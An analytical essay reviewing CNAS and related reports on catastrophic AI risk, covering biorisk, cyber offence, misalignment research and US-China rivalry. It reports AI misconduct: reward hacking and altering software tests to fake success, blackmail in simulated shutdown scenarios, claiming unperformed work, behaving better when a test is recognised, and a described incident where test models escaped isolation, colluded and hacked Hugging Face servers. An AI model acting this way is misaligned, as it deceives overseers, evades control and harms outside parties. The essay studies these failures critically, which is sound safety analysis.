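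Two months after their first report, Drexel and Withers applied the four dimensions to biology in CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024). They start with dangers that exist without AI. Well-meaning scientists have accidents, and policymakers have historically underestimated this risk while the number of high-risk laboratories has grown. States, above all the Soviet Union, have had large weapons programmes, but they have good reason not to use germs that could infect their own people. Terrorists and apocalyptic groups have tried biological attacks with limited success, because the work is difficult. In 2023 Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, told a Senate hearing that classified records, which the public cannot check, contained "fairly recent close-ish calls".

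AI could weaken both restraints. Drexel and Withers are most concerned about chatbots that help amateurs with the difficult work. Much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by practice and not from books, and beginners get stuck when an experiment fails for no obvious reason. A model that could find the fault would speed up the cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. The amateur would still have to produce, store and spread the agent.

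AI might eventually help scientists design a disease that affects only certain genetic groups or regions, which would remove a state's main reason not to use one as a weapon. Scientists might also use the same methods to make a virus more contagious and deadlier. Drexel and Withers call these abilities speculative and note that the technical obstacles may be insurmountable.

Technical faults, automation and competition add to the risk. A model's safeguards may fail to block hazardous information. Automated laboratories could make dangerous work easier for non-specialists. Companies or countries racing for profit may neglect safety.

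Drexel and Withers judged from the evidence available in 2024 that AI had so far made only a marginal difference to biological risk. They cited a RAND exercise in which teams planned attacks with or without a language model, and the models of that time did not measurably change the risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of such research, found the field immature and often speculative, and saw no immediate danger from existing models. However, the RAND exercise tested planning, while Drexel and Withers worry most about AI's help in the laboratory. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about that risk, even for the models it covered.

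They did not try to predict a date, which they called "a fool's errand". They instead named four developments to watch:

- how well general-purpose models can give instructions for advanced biological experiments;
- how far automated laboratories, and "cloud labs" that run experiments for paying customers, reduce the need for expertise;
- research into why some people's genes make them more vulnerable to infectious disease;
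- progress in precisely engineering viruses.

The first two would let more people attempt an attack. The other two would make the worst attack more harmful, or more useful to a government. This list is more practical than the four dimensions because a testing office could measure how each item changes from year to year.

Their advice includes stricter screening by companies that make DNA to order, regular tests of AI models that cover every stage of making and using a weapon, and more flexible biodefences. In the long term, they would consider licences for a small group of biological design tools (AI systems that help scientists design molecules or organisms), only if the tools approach catastrophic abilities.

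Other institutions have since found many of the same gaps. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, called for government testing of biological design tools. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, US rules still do not bind every private company that makes DNA, and health authorities often identify an outbreak only after it has begun to spread. Both weaknesses would matter even if AI added nothing to the risk, so fixing them is a sensible place to start while the evidence on AI remains thin.

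### Will AI help cyber attackers or defenders?

In cyberspace, attackers start with an advantage because they need only one way into a network, while defenders have to protect all of it. Withers argues that AI has on balance reduced this advantage. Defensive systems can examine billions of data points around the clock and react as fast as an automated attack. Defenders can also share what they learn, whereas attackers usually have to work in secret. But he thinks attackers could regain the advantage as models improve.

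One reason is that the best AI models cost much more to run than ordinary security software, which a company can use everywhere because running it costs almost nothing. The models also do better the longer they run. Suppose a company has 10,000 systems, and examining one thoroughly with the best model costs $1,000. Checking them all costs $10 million, but an attacker can examine 20 of them for $20,000. If 5 per cent of the systems contain a flaw that the model can exploit, the attacker has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

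Falling prices work against this. Withers reports that the cost of using a model of any given ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, so a year later the company could run the same check for $1 million. On these figures, the attacker's advantage is greatest just after a new model appears. Withers suggests that developers could release a powerful model in phases, so that the people who maintain critical software can find and repair flaws first. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether stronger models find every flaw that weaker ones find, which he leaves open. If they do not, an attacker with an older model could still find a flaw the defenders had missed.

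The other big change he foresees is that AI could make cyberattacks much faster to prepare. An attack takes effect quickly, but a sophisticated one can take months and thousands of hours of work to prepare. Governments rarely know months ahead which computers they will need to disable on a particular day, which helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. AI that automated the whole "kill chain", from reconnaissance to the final damage, could remove the delay. A state that could quickly disable a rival's systems would have more to gain from striking first, and the victim might suffer irreversible harm before diplomats could act.

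Such an attack would also be harder to detect. Human hackers usually send instructions to their software inside the victim's network, and defenders can spot the traffic. That is how investigators uncovered much of the Russian intrusion through the software company SolarWinds. An AI system that made its own decisions would need fewer instructions, or none.

Unreliable AI also suits attackers better than defenders. A criminal can still profit from a tool that fails four times in ten, but a hospital cannot operate if its security system wrongly shuts down four computers in ten. Reckless attackers also accept damage to bystanders. Russia aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukrainian businesses in 2017, but it spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion in losses. An autonomous weapon that its makers only partly understood could spread in the same way.

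Withers admits that he gives more space to a shift in favour of attackers because it would be so destabilising, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger, so his report is better read as a warning than a forecast. He also describes no cyberattack that clearly meets the CNAS definition of a catastrophe. NotPetya was very costly but did not clearly overwhelm a national government.

### Is AI still a marginal factor?

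In June 2024 Drexel and Withers wrote that current AI systems did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risk in any one field, at least not obviously. They found this encouraging because it gave government and industry time to build safeguards.

That judgement is now out of date for cyberattacks. In September 2025, Withers called AI's practical effects largely incremental and a fully autonomous AI hacker speculative, because models tended to lose focus during long tasks. He also cited METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the length would more than quadruple in the 15 months after his report. Leading models now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

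In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test, in an incident that also involved the AI company Hugging Face. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* presents it as an early case of dangerous capability and loss of control making each other worse. This was one incident and not a catastrophe, but it means autonomous AI hackers are no longer just speculation.

The biological risk is less clear. The studies behind the word "marginal" tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so they cannot show whether today's models are safe. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a large biological attack. That period ended in July 2026, but the absence of such an attack would not prove him wrong, because his warning was about ability, not intent.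 Only tests of what people can do with current models could settle the question, which is why Drexel and Withers wanted them repeated regularly.

Drexel and Withers also thought the use of AI in high-risk fields was at an early stage. By 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, in its report *Converging Risks*, said AI was already entering biological research, cyber operations and military decision-making, and changing how their dangers interact. The report drew on meetings organised with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The New Lines Institute (2026) was more sceptical about how far such use can go, since general-purpose models are still not reliable enough for safety-critical work. Both accounts can be right, because organisations often adopt technology before it is reliable enough, and the integration problems in *Catalyzing Crisis* are most dangerous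 when they do.

Hoffmann (2025) reports in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that incidents of harm from AI have surged as more people use it. More use produces more incidents even if each use is as safe as before, so the increase alone does not show that catastrophe has become more likely. But these smaller failures give investigators more cases from which to learn how AI failures spread.

### What the framework cannot do

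*Catalyzing Crisis* contains no probabilities, so an official with money for three projects cannot tell which of the 22 issues to choose. Danzig also declined to estimate the risk of losing control, and any figure would be partly guesswork because there is so little experience of serious AI accidents. But engineers who build aircraft or reactors have to say how much risk is acceptable. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), talk of an arms race and of existential risk has helped AI developers replace such established limits with looser ones of their own. This criticism applies less to Drexel and Withers than to people who dwell on extinction, but they still give officials no limit to enforce.

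In 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton had to judge the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) sought a similar estimate for AI by surveying national security professionals. According to the institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

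Compton could calculate his risk from physics, whereas the survey records opinions. Someone who sees a 1 per cent risk and would accept none would give the same answer as someone who sees a 50 per cent risk and would accept 20 per cent. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and the survey's designers assumed that AI could become extraordinarily powerful. The survey is good evidence that some former senior officials and retired officers are concerned, but weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

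The categories also overlap. "Release and proliferation" appears under integration, although the developer decides whether to release a model. Social resilience appears under the conditions of development, although it describes the society that suffers the crisis. This matters little in a checklist, but anyone who added up the risks in each category would count some of them twice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the subject into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. That scheme makes it easier to identify who or what caused the harm, while the CNAS scheme covers operators and machinery more closely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares several such schemes and adds causal pathways from a hazard to the final harm. Pathways suit the power grid better than categories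 do, because they show at which step someone could have stopped the blackout.

The decision to set existential risk aside is harder to defend. Distinguishing it from catastrophic risk is useful because the remedies differ. Stockpiles, repair crews and practised plans help a country recover from a catastrophe, but they are no use after extinction. Still, a danger does not deserve more attention just because it is less speculative. A one in 100 chance of an event that kills a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, while a one in 10,000 chance of an event that kills all eight billion means 800,000. Both probabilities are invented, and sceptics can fairly answer that nobody knows the real ones. But Drexel and Withers do not know them either, so while they can show that catastrophic risks fit the work of national security officials better, they cannot show that these risks matter more.

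The two kinds of risk may also share causes. The CNAS framework includes alignment and loss of control among the technical problems that could contribute to a catastrophe, and both are central to most arguments about extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that society should not focus on existential risk alone, because lesser dangers contribute to it. If they are right, much of the work that Drexel and Withers recommend, especially better testing of models, would reduce both kinds of risk.

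## What do CNAS authors say about AI models that act against their operators?

Drexel and Withers listed misalignment as one of 22 issues in 2024. Two years later, Withers wrote a CNAS paper about it, *Off Target* (2026), with Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu. They argue that the main limit on AI in national security is shifting from what models can do to whether agencies can trust them. Earlier models could not plan an operation or sift intelligence unaided. Newer ones may be able to, but they are most useful with wide access to data, command systems and the internet, and an agency should grant that access only if it can rely on them. The danger is that an AI system will act beyond human direction or correction, which is a newer sense of "loss of control" than Danzig's.

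### How misalignment differs from unreliability

Making an unreliable system more capable helps, because it has the right objective and sometimes misses it. More capability can make matters worse when a system is misaligned, meaning it has the wrong objective. If a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, a more capable version will find more of them.

Misalignment is also harder to detect in tests, because a model with the wrong objective can behave correctly until conditions change. The resulting errors tend to build on one another. An imperfect logistics program wastes some fuel here and there, but a misaligned one could create the same weakness throughout a supply chain.

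Withers, Kim and Chiu describe two ways AI models come to act against their operators. One is specification gaming, also called reward hacking. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, people watched a robot arm through a camera and gave it feedback on how well it grasped objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Models that write code can similarly exploit loopholes in the automated checks on their work.

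In goal misgeneralisation, the training score rewards the right goal, but the system learns a different one that happened to earn the same score. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. One level with the coin elsewhere would have exposed the fault, but a thousand more of the original kind would not, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score on all of them. A military would find it hard to know which situations would expose such a fault in its own systems. For example, a system trained to win battles may never have encountered a case in which winning the battle starts a larger war.

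### Why reinforcement learning adds pressure

Older models learned to do useful work mostly as a by-product of learning to predict text. Since late 2024, a growing share of progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, including any cheating that passed the check.

A hypothetical example shows how hard this is to prevent. Suppose a model can honestly solve 30 per cent of a set of difficult tasks, while exploiting a loophole passes the check 90 per cent of the time. If the developer catches half of the cheating and gives it no reward, cheating is still rewarded 45 per cent of the time. The developer would have to catch more than two-thirds of it before honest work was rewarded more often. On an impossible task, honest work is never rewarded, so cheating does better if it ever succeeds.

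*Off Target* cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to reward hack in one setting became more prone to sabotage and deception in others. When researchers told a model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it did not develop the wider bad behaviour.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can sometimes spot an intention to deceive there. Withers and his co-authors warn government buyers that rejecting every model with suspicious reasoning would encourage developers to train the reasoning to look clean, which would hide any intention to deceive without removing it.

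Developers have made uneven progress. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much more capable than earlier models but much more prone to reward hacking. Some later releases were more capable and better behaved.

### Are the experiments too contrived?

In June 2025 Anthropic put leading models into simulated companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to decommission it and was having an affair, and the models tested regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers agreed that a model in ordinary use was unlikely to meet so many prompts to misbehave at once. *Off Target* accepts the criticism and adds that misalignment had so far been more severe in experiments than in real use. But it argues that a failure in a contrived setting still counts as a failure and limits what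 a developer can promise about any other setting.

That fairly answers anyone who dismisses the experiments altogether, but the experiments still do not show how often a model will misbehave in practice. The paper's examples of milder misbehavior are more useful for estimating that. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes invented facts and citations and claimed to have done things it had not, while its written reasoning contradicted the claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered software tests so that a failed coding task looked like a success.

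Tests can also understate how much a model misbehaves. On some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

Suppose that two models would each misbehave in 10 per cent of real cases but never in a test they recognise. If one recognises 10 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9 per cent. If the other recognises 80 per cent, its measured rate is 2 per cent, so it looks more than four times safer even though both are equally safe. This matters for the paper's evidence of improvement, because Sonnet 4.5 is among the later releases that it cites as better behaved. Some of that improvement may be real, but nobody can tell how much from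 the test results alone.

### Why military models may be harder to align

War produces situations that no training data covered, and enemies try to create more of them, so a hidden fault is more likely to surface. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A military model may have to withhold information from a user without the right clearance, deceive an enemy or help to use force, but only when authorized. Even a small divergence could matter, for example if a model misjudged a lawful operation and reported its operators to outsiders.

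Withers, Kim and Chiu also suggest that stories about military AI turning on its makers could influence models trained on them. They say only that the risk may be higher in military settings, and acknowledge that researchers have barely studied whether such settings make models behave worse. Their argument about conflicting rules is stronger than the one about stories, because anyone who writes instructions for a military model will have to deal with those conflicts.

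CNAS authors worry most about two kinds of model. The first is skilled at cyberattacks and could do harm that its operators cannot reverse. The second helps to build its successors, by writing training data or grading new versions, and could pass a fault on to them.

### What *Off Target* recommends

The paper first recommends that agencies treat alignment as a separate problem from reliability when they buy, test and deploy AI. The government would have to hire specialists to do this. The paper also recommends adding alignment to the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for evaluating advanced models. Finally, it recommends that agencies build test environments that closely resemble their real systems and check that their safeguards would still hold if a model worked against them.

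CNAS authors advise agencies that use AI in sensitive work to consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that a fault in one model does not affect all of that work and one model can check another. They want independent evaluators to have a larger role because developers have a conflict of interest. They also propose cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets, since a buyer who has only the finished model may be unable to find, let alone remove, a fault that arose in training.

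*Off Target* predicts that companies will underinvest in alignment while they compete for customers. It proposes research funding from bodies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also recommends that the government give outside experts security clearances in advance, so that officials can call them in during a crisis.

Coefficient Giving, which also funds alignment research, paid for the paper. The recommendations would create more work for alignment researchers, but most are a small burden compared with the harm a misaligned military system might cause.

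### A warning about agents

Two weeks earlier, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) had sent CAISI advice on a narrower subject, AI agents, in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*. They argue that an organisation needs to trust ordinary software only to carry out instructions correctly, but must also trust an agent's judgement. Engineers can trace a software fault to particular lines of code, repair it and confirm the repair. An agent's behaviour comes from billions of parameters, so engineers may not find a single cause or know whether retraining has removed the fault everywhere.

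Human approval does not solve this if the agent decides when to ask for it. If an agent takes 50 actions and submits only three for approval, the result is "an illusion of oversight". This is a new form of Danzig's complaint about humans in the loop. Hayum and colleagues want developers to set the checkpoints by default, since most users will never set them.

They also ask CAISI to study how large groups of agents behave together, help write a common list of warning signs, and develop standards for agents to verify each other's identity. They want developers to teach the principles behind good behaviour during training rather than only reward results. Without better safeguards, they predict, organisations will either hold back from using agents or adopt them unchecked "until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction".

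### The Hugging Face incident

Four months later, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July 2026. The test measured skill at cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for it. The models left the isolated test environment, gained internet access and searched for the test's answers, though no human had told them to. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

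A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported much that matches the CNAS papers from March. Reward hacking was a primary cause of the incident, and complex cheating had become more common during a training run used to produce the main model involved. Very hard tasks made the problem worse. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate, and some adopted goals from others. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, and further hacking could not raise their scores. OpenAI now trains models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, and rewards them for doing so instead of cheating.

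Most of the public information about this comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide an outside check in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but they had only six days on OpenAI's premises.

Axios also reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. That weakens the advice to buy from two developers, because a second supplier protects an agency only if its model fails in different ways. Companies that use similar training methods may produce models with similar faults.

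### Four priorities for Washington

Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan called the incident a warning shot in CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). They cited a METR finding that, on its hardest tasks, cheating was involved in at least one in six of the successes of frontier models. (METR's president, Chris Painter, is also an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, according to CNAS's *The White House’s Secret AI Rules* (2026).) They set four priorities:

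- Alignment research: officials should bring AI companies together to keep it from falling far behind capabilities, and the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission could assure companies that good-faith cooperation on alignment does not break antitrust law.
- Internal models: the White House should extend its existing AI oversight to powerful models that companies use only in-house, which in early 2026 were about two months ahead of public ones.
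- Information: companies should have to report serious incidents, including those inside their own systems, and explain how they monitor their models.
- Government expertise: CAISI should have a much larger budget.

OpenAI's later findings support two of these proposals. The main model in the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only before release would not have covered it. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. Scanlon and Egan want to know about the monitoring as well as the incidents because a company cannot report an incident it has not recognised.

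The CNAS authors' first priority, alignment, is the least certain to work. They describe it as an immature science that still needs new discoveries. Meetings and antitrust guidance can remove obstacles to those discoveries but cannot determine when they will happen.

### *Sovereign Agents*

CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, by Hayum, Egan and Withers, argues that AI agents may soon be able to pursue their own survival indefinitely outside human control, and that this could become irreversible. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) distinguishes such agents from ones that only misbehave during a task.

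*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, summarises the recommendations. Leading AI companies should name this risk in their safety frameworks and test for it. Lawmakers should require transparency and incident reports, and developers should work with government agencies on secure test sites and ways to shut agents down. The recommendations also include a public-private body like the Conficker Working Group, the coalition that fought a computer worm in 2009. Finally, Congress should make anyone who releases a sovereign agent liable for the harm it does.

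Current law may not settle who pays. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that lawyers and lawmakers are debating whether the main federal hacking statute, consumer protection rules or a new law should cover what agents do. "Release" is also ambiguous. It plainly covers someone who deliberately sets an agent loose, but less plainly a company whose model gets out during a test, as happened in July. If the authors are right that loss of control could be irreversible, liability will help mainly by making people careful beforehand.

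### Did the models go "rogue"?

Scanlon and Egan write that one of OpenAI's models "went rogue", which suggests a rebellion, an idea Scharre had dismissed in 2019. OpenAI's first account was much less dramatic, describing the models as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". Scanlon and Egan also say that the models acted just to cheat on a test. Their argument does not depend on a rebellion, because misalignment as they define it requires no hostility and the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same whatever drove the models.

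The narrow-goal account leaves out some of what OpenAI had found by August. Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun gathering access and information for the group. Others saw what was happening and refused to take part. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the company for wrongly treating the problem as mostly prosaic. "Rogue" is therefore a reasonable description of how far some agents strayed from their instructions, but a poor one of the agents' motives and of those that refused.

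### One word for several failures

CNAS authors apply "misalignment" to a very wide range of behaviour. Scanlon and Egan use it both for a model that removed sorting errors from a list by deleting the list and for the attack on Hugging Face. They suggest, in effect, that the underlying problem is the same and that its consequences grow with a model's abilities. The cause may be the same, but the remedies differ. In the Hugging Face case, better training might have changed what OpenAI's models attempted, stronger isolation could have stopped them regardless, and a clearer chain of responsibility could have ended the episode sooner.

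In the CSIS commentary *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) puts more weight on the second and third of these, blaming the companies' cybersecurity and government oversight of AI. OpenAI's figures partly support him. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI's monitoring system, which was not running on the July test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

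*Off Target* separates misalignment from unreliability and from sabotage by an enemy, but notes that many of the same tools help against misalignment and sabotage. Scanlon and Egan call for stronger internal security as well as better alignment. According to Hermes, *Sovereign Agents* distinguishes agents that escape while pursuing a limited task from agents that try to survive indefinitely, and places the incidents of summer 2026 in the first group. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* adds that a "sovereign" agent need not be "rogue", since it could run independently without turning against anyone. The summer's incidents are therefore strong evidence that better isolation and monitoring are needed now, but much weaker evidence that agents will soon seek survival for its own sake.

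## Does rivalry with China make AI more dangerous?

The models that broke into Hugging Face were American, but people in Washington often answer calls for caution by saying that delay would help China. CNAS authors disagree about how strong that argument is. In 2019 Paul Scharre wrote that belief in a race was itself the danger. In 2025 Bill Drexel urged the United States to get as far ahead of China as it could, partly because he expected China to be more careless. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes wrote that the United States would have to compete and coordinate with China at the same time.

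### Is there an AI arms race?

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Scharre argued in Foreign Affairs' *Killer Apps* (2019) that each country had less to fear from falling behind than from a general rush to deploy unsafe systems. He warned that countries eager to win could endanger themselves as much as their opponents.

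In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) tested the phrase "arms race" against the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which rival nations raise their military spending abnormally fast because of one another. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent and sometimes 20 to 25. Military AI spending was far too small to produce such growth. By one outside estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Doubling that would have raised the budget by less than 1 per cent. To raise it by 10 per cent, AI spending would have had to grow about fifteenfold in a year.

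Scharre also objects that AI is not a weapon. He compares it to electricity, and expects the largest advantages to come from civilian uses that make a whole economy more productive. Industrialisation gave Europe this kind of advantage in the 19th century. China's share of world manufacturing fell from roughly a third in 1790 to 6 per cent in 1900, when Europe's share was 62 per cent. So he accepts that countries have good reason to want AI and may well be in a technology race.

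Scharre's spending figures are now old, and the growth since then has been mostly commercial. Amazon invested $100 billion in 2025, according to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, up $20 billion from the year before. That 25 per cent rise is at the top of Wallace's range for an arms race. Google invested $85 billion and Meta $72 billion. Scharre can still argue that this is not an *arms* race, since these are companies building data centres. But the danger he describes comes from haste, and companies can rush as much as militaries can.

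### How could belief in a race cause accidents?

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is a better name for the situation. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and they respond, which can leave both sides worse off. Germany, for example, worried about French work on gas before it used poison gas in the First World War. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither army gained much.

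Rivalry over AI could lead to a competition in speed. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate more to keep up, which would make a "flash war" more likely. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks, Scharre raised the further problem of how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed.

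The other result is what he calls a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries field AI before they have finished testing it. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem called vortex ring state. The same problem later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme's manager admitted that a funding deadline had mattered more than complete testing.

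Slow bureaucracy does not stop armed forces from taking risks with new technology. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first operational deployment, but it went into production before its first test flight. Armed forces are also used to accidents, which caused nearly 32 per cent of all deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020.

These examples show that a military will cut tests under pressure, but not that the pressure comes from a foreign rival. In the V-22's case, it came from a budget deadline at home. Scharre's claim that rivalry would make things worse is plausible, but he has no military AI accident to prove it. He also grants that armed forces have strong reasons to want weapons that work.

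He therefore recommends that states pay for proper testing and let others see that they do. Money spent on test ranges and safety research is a "costly signal", more convincing than a speech because a government that did not care about safety would be unlikely to pay for it. He also wants leaders to stop announcing an arms race. But Pentagon leaders later judged, in their AI strategy of January 2026, that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

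### A two-state example

A small invented example shows when haste makes sense for each state and still leaves both worse off. Two equal rivals compete to field a new AI system, and winning is worth 10 points. If both are cautious, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A state that rushes alone raises its chance to 70 per cent and cuts its rival's to 30. If both rush, the chances go back to 50 per cent. Each state that rushes also adds 10 percentage points to the risk of an accident, which would hurt both of them equally. A state's expected score is therefore:

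10 × chance of winning − cost of an accident × chance of an accident

| Cost of an accident to each state | Own choice | Score if the rival is cautious | Score if the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Caution | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | Rush | 6 | 3 |
| 30 | Caution | 5 | 0 |
| 30 | Rush | 4 | −1 |

When the penalty for an accident is 10, a state scores higher by rushing whatever its rival does (6 instead of 5 if the rival is cautious, 3 instead of 2 if the rival rushes). Both states therefore rush and score 3, although each would score 5 if both were cautious. When the penalty is 30, caution scores higher whatever the rival does, so both states are cautious even without a treaty.

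The result depends on how much leaders think they stand to win. Rushing raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points and the chance of an accident by 10, so it makes sense whenever winning is worth more than half the harm an accident would do. If that harm is 30, a prize of 10 is too small to rush for. If speeches about ruling the world persuade both governments that the prize is worth 20, they will rush, even though the danger of the technology itself hasn't changed.

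Beliefs about the rival can matter too. Suppose an accident still subtracts 30 points and the prize is again worth 10, but a cautious state loses 2 extra points whenever its rival rushes, perhaps because its allies lose confidence in it. Caution then scores −2 instead of 0 against a rival that rushes, so rushing, at −1, becomes the better reply. Caution is still the best reply to a cautious rival. Two states will therefore stay careful if they trust each other, but they will race if they expect a race, even if neither wanted one. Scharre worries about this case, and it is the one in which careless talk of a race does the most harm.

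The example treats each country as a single player, but the companies that build the most capable models also compete with one another. It also assumes that both governments know how much harm an accident would do. Danzig and Scharre both doubt that anyone can know this about a new technology, and a government that underestimates the harm will rush when it should not.

### Would a catastrophe begin in China?

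Drexel accepts that racing has dangers but thinks they are greater on the Chinese side. He and Hannah Kelley, then also at CNAS, argued this in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), using Chernobyl as their example. The worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War happened at an obscure power station in Ukraine while the rival powers worried about each other's bombs. A flawed reactor and a series of operator errors caused it, and an authoritarian government bungled the response. The explosion released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb. Drexel and Kelley warned that Beijing's haste had invited disaster before and could do so again with AI.

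In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel considers three things that could affect the risk of an AI catastrophe: agreements between governments, international industry forums and each country's own safety culture. He judges that China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest source of danger, despite the country's regulations.

Since August 2023, China has held companies that offer generative AI to the public responsible for what it produces. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator. But the rules are largely about content, including political content, and they exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, so they would not have covered a Chinese accident like the one at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased prototype. Drexel is right that having regulations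 is different from having a safety culture, but American companies had the same gap in safety culture and did not have the regulations.

The incidents of 2026 fit his claim poorly. Anthropic found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's had an open connection that an outside vendor should not have given them. Leaving a connection open is a failure of simple safety measures, as Drexel and Kelley said of Chernobyl. Sherman (2026) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a Chinese open-source model helped defend Hugging Face. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a quick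 rollout of the company's latest model, one of those involved in the hack, as Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported.

Still, counting public incidents is a poor way to compare the two countries. Suppose Chinese laboratories had ten such accidents in a year and disclosed one, while American laboratories had five and disclosed four. The United States would appear to have had four times as many accidents as China when it actually had half as many. Nobody outside China knows the true figures, and secrecy is part of what worries Drexel.

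Drexel's own comparison also suggests a better test, which is how far accidents spread more than whether they happen. The United States had a reactor accident too, at Three Mile Island, but nobody died. By that standard, the American incidents of 2026 look more like Three Mile Island, because the victim noticed the attack and announced it, and OpenAI admitted its part within days. This gives Drexel some support, although nothing in the incidents shows that China would have handled them worse.

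The two countries may also face different kinds of accidents. American companies have the most capable models, so new kinds of failure will probably appear there first. The Chinese government has focused much of its effort on getting AI widely used, "really pushing this diffusion agenda", as Ruby Scanlon put it in a comment reprinted by CNAS. That makes it easier to imagine a accident like Chernobyl in China, caused by a badly run AI system in an ordinary power station or hospital. Safety cultures also change. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011 and killed 40 people, Chinese investigators blamed badly designed signals and lax management, and the railways cut their speeds. The evidence justifies worrying about China's safety culture, but not much confidence that a catastrophe would start there rather than in the United States.

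### What if one country builds artificial general intelligence?

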